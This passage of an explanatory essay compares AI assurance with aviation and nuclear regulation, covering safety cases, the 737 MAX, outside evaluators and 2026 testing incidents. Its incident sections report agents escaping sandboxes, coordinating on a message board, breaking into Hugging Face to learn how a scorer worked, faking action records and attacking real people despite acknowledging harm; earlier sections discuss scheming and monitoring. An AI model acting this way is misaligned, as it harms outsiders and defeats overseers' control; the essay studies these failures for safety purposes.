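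Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on the assurance of critical computer systems, identify this gap in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worry that developers lack theories to predict how a model will behave, don't specify which risks are tolerable, and define the system too narrowly. Companies have made the most progress on the last point, and their safety cases now cover monitoring, security and staff procedures as well as the model. They still have no theory of model behaviour, and there is no agreed limit on risk.

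### A system that may work against its operators

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubts the comparison for a more basic reason. He thinks safety engineering is mainly a way of managing complexity, while the worst AI risks are adversarial. Unlike a pump, a misaligned model might look for the moment when its failure would do the most damage. Probabilities based on its past behaviour would then be of little use, because the model may have been waiting for a better opportunity.

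Nuclear regulators also have to consider attackers, but they handle them separately from accidents and don't put the probability of a terrorist attack into a fault tree. The NRC defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel, and stages mock attacks to test the guards. These mock attacks are similar to what red teams do for AI. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases apart, and that combining them is difficult.

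The nuclear version still has an advantage because the guards know roughly what human attackers can do, while a developer has to estimate a new model's abilities from the model's own test results. Shlegeris's objection is therefore strong for deliberate sabotage by a model. Ordinary safety engineering is good at finding the many failures that involve no opponent, such as Anthropic's missing filters, so the objection is weaker for those.

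Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases in time. According to Mylius's summary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Greenblatt argues that developers would struggle to secure their models well enough and to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. He also thinks that the format could damage people's reasoning, and that companies should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence throughout development.

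That answers the complaint about the format but not the forecast, which has been fairly accurate so far. OpenAI treats rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, and Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk got worse between February and August. Both companies have kept developing more capable models.

### What a fault tree for AI would need

Even a company with plenty of time would lack the failure rates needed for a fault tree. Engineers know how often a pump fails because they have watched thousands of similar pumps for decades. A frontier model may be in use for only a few months before a new one replaces it. Its failure rate also depends on who uses it, as with other software.

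The parts aren't independent either. OpenAI now trains its models inside sandboxes, puts these inside virtual machines (simulated computers that add another layer of isolation), and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If each layer stopped 99 in 100 escape attempts and the layers failed independently, one attempt in a million would succeed. But a model skilled enough to break one layer may be skilled enough to break the others. If one in ten of a layer's failures also meant that the others failed, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the whole arrangement, which is a better guide than multiplying the layers' failure rates, although the results may not hold for a stronger model.

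AI developers also have no complete list of possible accidents. Lee and colleagues explain that classical safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe from misalignment, including poisoned training data for later models and a model that copies itself to outside computers, and claims that the list is sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds this argument unsatisfying because it seems to amount to saying that the company tried hard and could think of no others.

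The nuclear list was incomplete too, as Three Mile Island showed. But physics limits what a reactor can do. Engineers know how much heat the fuel can produce and how much radioactive material it contains, so they can build a containment that can withstand accidents they did not foresee. Nobody knows a comparable upper limit on what a future model could do.

### Looking for hazards in the whole organisation

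Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson helped develop, doesn't require failure rates. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail and car making. Mylius proposes it for AI companies, whose published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards.

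The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. Next they map who or what controls each process, including managers, engineers, software and AI agents, and what information each controller receives. They then ask how each control action on the map could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

Take an engineer who can pause a training run when a monitor raises the alarm. The method prompts the analysts to consider four possibilities:

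- The engineer doesn't pause the run when it is dangerous.
- The engineer pauses it when pausing does harm, perhaps by shutting down a monitor that runs on the same computers.
- The engineer pauses it too late.
- The engineer lets it restart too soon.

The first possibility might occur because a monitor misses the behaviour, an alert goes to somebody on holiday, or the engineer has stopped reading alerts after too many false alarms. Testing the model alone would reveal none of these problems. The same questions about Anthropic's filters would have included what happens if a filter doesn't run on some of the traffic, and how anyone would find out.

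The method can require little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if the company had done the analysis at the start and fixed them, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents. Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, though a developer would then rely on a model to find weaknesses in its own supervision.

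STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't show that a risk is below a government's limit. It also treats the model as one controller among many and doesn't explain what happens inside it. A developer that used STPA would still have to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave, with all the difficulties of behavioural testing. But the developer would have a better list of the ways its own staff and software could fail to stop that misbehaviour, and could fix many of these failures without knowing how likely they were.

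## Who checks the developer's tests

A government agency can refuse to approve an aircraft, a drug or a reactor, and the company has to prove that its product is acceptable. The agency can withhold approval until the evidence is sufficient, without having to show that the product is dangerous.

These agencies do little of the testing themselves. FAA pilots fly some of the certification flights, and nuclear inspectors watch some of the tests at a plant, but the company designs most tests, runs them and writes up the results. An agency's power to refuse approval is therefore useful only if the agency understands what it is approving.

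### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

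US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this, and a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw them. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

Boeing first described MCAS as a function for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on how far the system could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing had not properly updated the certification documents. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed tests were adequate.

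Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. A US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012. Several of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew this, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

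The House committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". But a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the certification system effective and delegation a necessary part of it. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and to check the assumptions behind critical features before delegating work on them.

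The FAA delegated so much because Boeing had more engineers and knew its own aircraft better. Any regulator of frontier AI would face the same problem, probably in a worse form. But once the FAA recognised the danger, it could act, and it grounded the MAX for 20 months.

### Who can block a model

No government agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. In the United States the main tester is CAISI, a federal centre that had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings, and that specialists from other parts of the government take part.

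In June President Trump ordered officials to develop a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. They finished it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies can decline to take part.

In September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that is also voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, while critics objected to its vague wording and reliance on self-policing. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim for a first board review by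 the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Britain's AISI also depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as it learned in September, of the US government. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and quotes an official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that only certain US organisations had access to it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

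The request coincided with the release on 22 September of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test them. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, though the British government played down its importance.

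On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had regained access to the latest models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of them. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 before their release. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

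The developer decides whether to release a model. CAISI, AISI and private evaluators such as METR can advise it to wait, and some of them can publish what they found, but none of them can block a release.

The White House has blocked access to models in practice, for example through the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These forceful interventions hardly resemble aircraft certification, in which the manufacturer knows in advance which rules it has to meet and how to show that it meets them.

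### What outside evaluators get to see

An evaluator that can't refuse approval can still find things the developer missed, if it has enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, what the developer tells it, and how much time it has.

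Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that went wrong.

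Evaluators usually have black-box access, which means they send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let evaluators train the model further. The probabilities can save a lot of work. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is short and they know its wording, they can calculate the rate directly from the probabilities.

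White-box access lets evaluators read and change activations anywhere in the network to look for test awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output. They can also find hidden behaviour that no reasonable number of questions would bring out.

Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Possible use |
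|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | A list of safeguards, brief statements about internal results | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Grey-box | Test methods, error rates of the filters | A model with much greater abilities |
| 3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, red-team transcripts | A release decision that depends on the outside result |

More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for too little of another. An evaluator with three days can't read a thousand pages of internal results, and one with complete information about the training data may still miss a behaviour that is visible only in the activations. Developers may also share very little information. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is helpful, but an evaluator can learn little from it about what those results were.

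Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone who sees enough of a model's output probabilities can work out details of its design, and a list of the filters' weaknesses would be useful to criminals. An evaluator that works for several companies could accidentally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, having evaluators work on site and giving them accounts that expire. Other industries already handle confidential inspections in similar ways.

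In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider the company as well as the model. They define auditing as checking a developer's claims about safety and security using information that isn't public, and they describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the second, they see more information, rely less on the company's word and consider the organisation's practices. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say that nobody yet knows how to carry out the third and fourth.

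The lowest level would not have been enough for the 737 MAX, because the FAA's main problem was that Boeing hadn't told it how MCAS had changed. Outsiders with longer and deeper access do find problems of this sort in AI companies. In 2026 METR listed two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own agents. In both, they found weaknesses that METR described as novel.

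### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest published look inside a frontier developer so far is METR's study of how much AI had already sped up AI research at Anthropic. If AI makes AI development much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared tests or safeguards for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

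METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

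The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than the twofold speed-up METR inferred for the models, and it is a good reason to have outsiders examine more than employees' opinions. METR (2026) had similarly criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that its framing and small sample made it weak evidence about the overall risk, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

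Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning in the November assessment. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It published a table describing the missing evidence as far as it could. METR acknowledges in its summary that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces that summary in German.

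Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would make the danger worse. This is a serious argument, since a public account of what makes AI research faster would help every competitor. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and readers cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for public safety or for the company's benefit.

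Even so, the arrangement revealed information that was missing from the public documents. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also read the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

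METR therefore had much of the inside knowledge that the FAA lacked about MCAS, but none of the FAA's authority. Even if METR had concluded that Anthropic should stop, the company could have carried on.

METR also depends on the companies for access, as it did in its first joint risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote each company a private report, and that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may worry about losing access. After reviewing Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, METR wrote that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

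In October Anthropic offered better terms for future work. It gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, the article reports, but banks can't send those inspectors away.

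METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and groups in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet those duties. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they release it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, a term Charnock and colleagues criticise as too vague for a company to know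 what to provide.

A developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report. But the European Commission can run its own evaluation, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission is the only body described here with a general legal power to take a frontier model off a market on safety grounds, although it would normally do so after release.

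California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is little to a company that spends billions on computing. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

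Members of the US Congress have made three proposals that would go further, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three proposals.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the rules for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures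 would take 18 months to start, and models can change a lot in that time. Eighteen months before GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's most capable public model was Claude Opus 4.

### Arguments about mandatory approval

Opponents of mandatory approval can fairly ask who would do the work. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The companies that a regulator would oversee can outbid both for staff. If the FAA, with decades of experience, could lose track of a single function on an aircraft, a new agency could easily approve a model it didn't understand.

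Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do much of the checking. A public body would license and inspect them, as the United States has done for the auditors of company accounts since the Enron scandal. This would ease the shortage of government experts, but it could also recreate Boeing's problem, since an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a search for other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they stand to gain from its proposals, but the 737 MAX suggests that their concern about independence is justified.

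Approval would also take time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart, and an outside evaluation of 20 business days would take up four of those weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may change the model considerably in that time. People who defend computer networks would also have to wait to use the new model.

A regulator could reduce the delay by requiring approval only for models that cross a capability threshold, and by starting its evaluation during training. Starting early would also help address risks that arise before release. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous in that period, through theft or through what they do inside the company. Anthropic had not released the models that accelerated its research in 2026, so a regulator that looked only at releases would not have examined them. Evaluators inside the company,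 as in the SAFE AI Act, would at least know that such models existed.

The need for secrecy supports having a regulator, even though companies often cite it to keep outsiders away. A government agency could have read all the evidence that Anthropic redacted and acted on it without publishing any of it, as aviation and nuclear regulators do with trade secrets. But every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency that held the details of every leading model would attract attackers who are much more skilled.

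The 737 MAX is also the usual example of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An AI regulator could come to serve the government's political interests as well. The administration that encouraged companies to police themselves also asked them to keep models from an ally's testers, and it might use a formal veto to reward friendly companies or put pressure on other countries. But it already has considerable informal power over releases, and a law with published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would probably make that power less arbitrary.

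Foreign models are harder to regulate. Any country can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, and China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did. Countries can also stop a foreign AI company from selling to their citizens, and the EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market. But once a developer anywhere publishes a model's weights, people can download them without asking a regulator, and no authority can recall the copies.

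Strict approval at home could therefore hold back the companies that obey it while people turn to foreign models that nobody has checked. How much this weakens the case for strict approval depends on how far behind the foreign models are. If they are six months behind, refusing to approve a model might keep a dangerous ability out of general use for about six months, which could be long enough to repair vulnerable software but probably not to stockpile vaccines. To gain more time, governments would have to agree on common limits, including with countries whose developers publish model weights.

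## When the test itself does harm

To find out whether a model can attack real computers, testers have to let it try, ideally somewhere it can't hurt anyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in hacking tests had acted against people or systems outside the test. The models reached the outside world in a different way each time, so the cases support different conclusions.

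### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access, but hundreds of them reached the internet and together broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

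OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May. Agents began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service, and some agents got onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a breakdown of that service in early July didn't know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

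METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments.

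The agents were apparently trying to pass their own tests. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they had also read that the scorer would check how they got the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier and passed without the attack.

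Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that they had no permission to attack another company. One paused for that reason, but carried on after another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI noticed something wrong only on 19 July, the day the agents took control of one of its own research clusters. Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion three days earlier.

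The incident shows that such agents can escape a sandbox their developer had tested, and can cooperate on an attack nobody ordered. It is little help in estimating how often they would do so in ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

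METR's inquiry had limits too. Its agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies from Sol but could not rule them out. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of agents' actions, though the fakes METR found were all small experiments.

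According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*, the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's account could help either side. The agents got out by using previously unknown flaws, which a developer could hardly have listed in advance, but OpenAI also accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

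### Real people as targets in AISI's evaluation

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a second case, which occurred during an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

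In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in what it found online. In another run, an agent left its account details in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

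AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone, but says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. Nobody was watching the runs live. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The numbers are small. Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, and the other nine runs with incidents were among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. The other five models had no incidents in the remaining 44 runs, about nine each. Nine clean runs are consistent with a true rate as high as 28%, so they don't show that those models would have behaved better. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

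AISI gives several causes. The agents kept looking for a way through a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had left internet access open without building any monitoring of how agents used it. It had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

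### Why Mythos 5 carried on

In October AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies of the attack on the open-source project. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

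Mythos 5 often reasoned wrongly that its targets were simulated, but it never argued that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tends to reason towards whatever conclusion lets it finish its task.

The one-sided mistakes could also come from training. A model that has seen many simulated tasks may expect every target to be simulated, and may treat a statement that one is real as part of the story. That would not easily explain why the agent carried on after agreeing that the attack would do harm, so AISI's explanation seems better, but both could be partly true. AISI had cautioned in August that it could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

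Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. The other models faced similar test conditions, so those conditions can't fully explain the attack. But the replays started from a chosen point in a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% rate doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in general.

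Anthropic had its own incidents, in which the testers were more clearly at fault. It found four cases in which Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the live internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner. Anthropic then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

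| Case | Internet access | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got past the barriers | Capable agents can defeat a tested sandbox |
| AISI | Granted on purpose | Agents can misuse access they need for the task |
| Anthropic | Connected by mistake, while the instructions said otherwise | A sandbox is only as good as its configuration |

### Informative tests and safe ones

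Switching off filters and allowing internet access both make a capability evaluation more informative but remove protections for outsiders. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Testers can avoid part of this dilemma by turning off only the safeguards that would interfere with the test. A filter that blocks hacking requests has to be off in a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that blocks only actions aimed outside the test can stay on, because a model doesn't need those actions to solve the task as intended. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers still learn that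 the model tried, which is what they need to know for a behavioural evaluation.

Internet access is harder to replace. Testers can install useful tools in advance or allow only a list of approved sites, but an agent that would have found a better tool elsewhere will then score lower than a real attacker could. They can also simulate the outside world, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for attacks outside its assignment. Those attacks harmed nobody, but a model can more easily recognise a simulation as a test. Testers who want to protect the public may have to accept somewhat less accurate results and allow for the error when they set thresholds.

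### New controls on tests and training

AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its limits on internet access, added monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and reconsidered how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

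AISI also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. This may be one of the easiest improvements to make, and tasks that were unsolvable, or seemed to be, contributed to both July incidents. OpenAI is working on the same problem in training, by rewarding models when they stop safely or report that a task is broken.

OpenAI's other changes were more expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, while staff strengthened the sandboxes. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that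 the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

These measures did not prevent another breach. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that on 2 September an internal research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month and restarted on 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it will continue to do so until its safeguards justify more access. The drawback is that models can't practise browsing the live web during training, which helps them learn to use it.

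OpenAI's own red-teaming supports such a strict rule. After July the company cut most of its research systems' connections to the internet but kept a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave some form of internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

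Even a well-isolated system may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and OpenAI now says much the same.

Official advice is moving in this direction. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, tells organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to limit its permissions and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

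Better security around evaluations would not cover training, where OpenAI's agents first communicated and reached the internet. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development and calls for new technical practices and controls at that stage. AISI wants to work these out with the companies and does not propose imposing them.

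### The test at Chernobyl

The worst accident in the history of nuclear power happened during a safety test. On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The plan was to reduce the reactor to about a quarter of full power and switch off the emergency cooling system.

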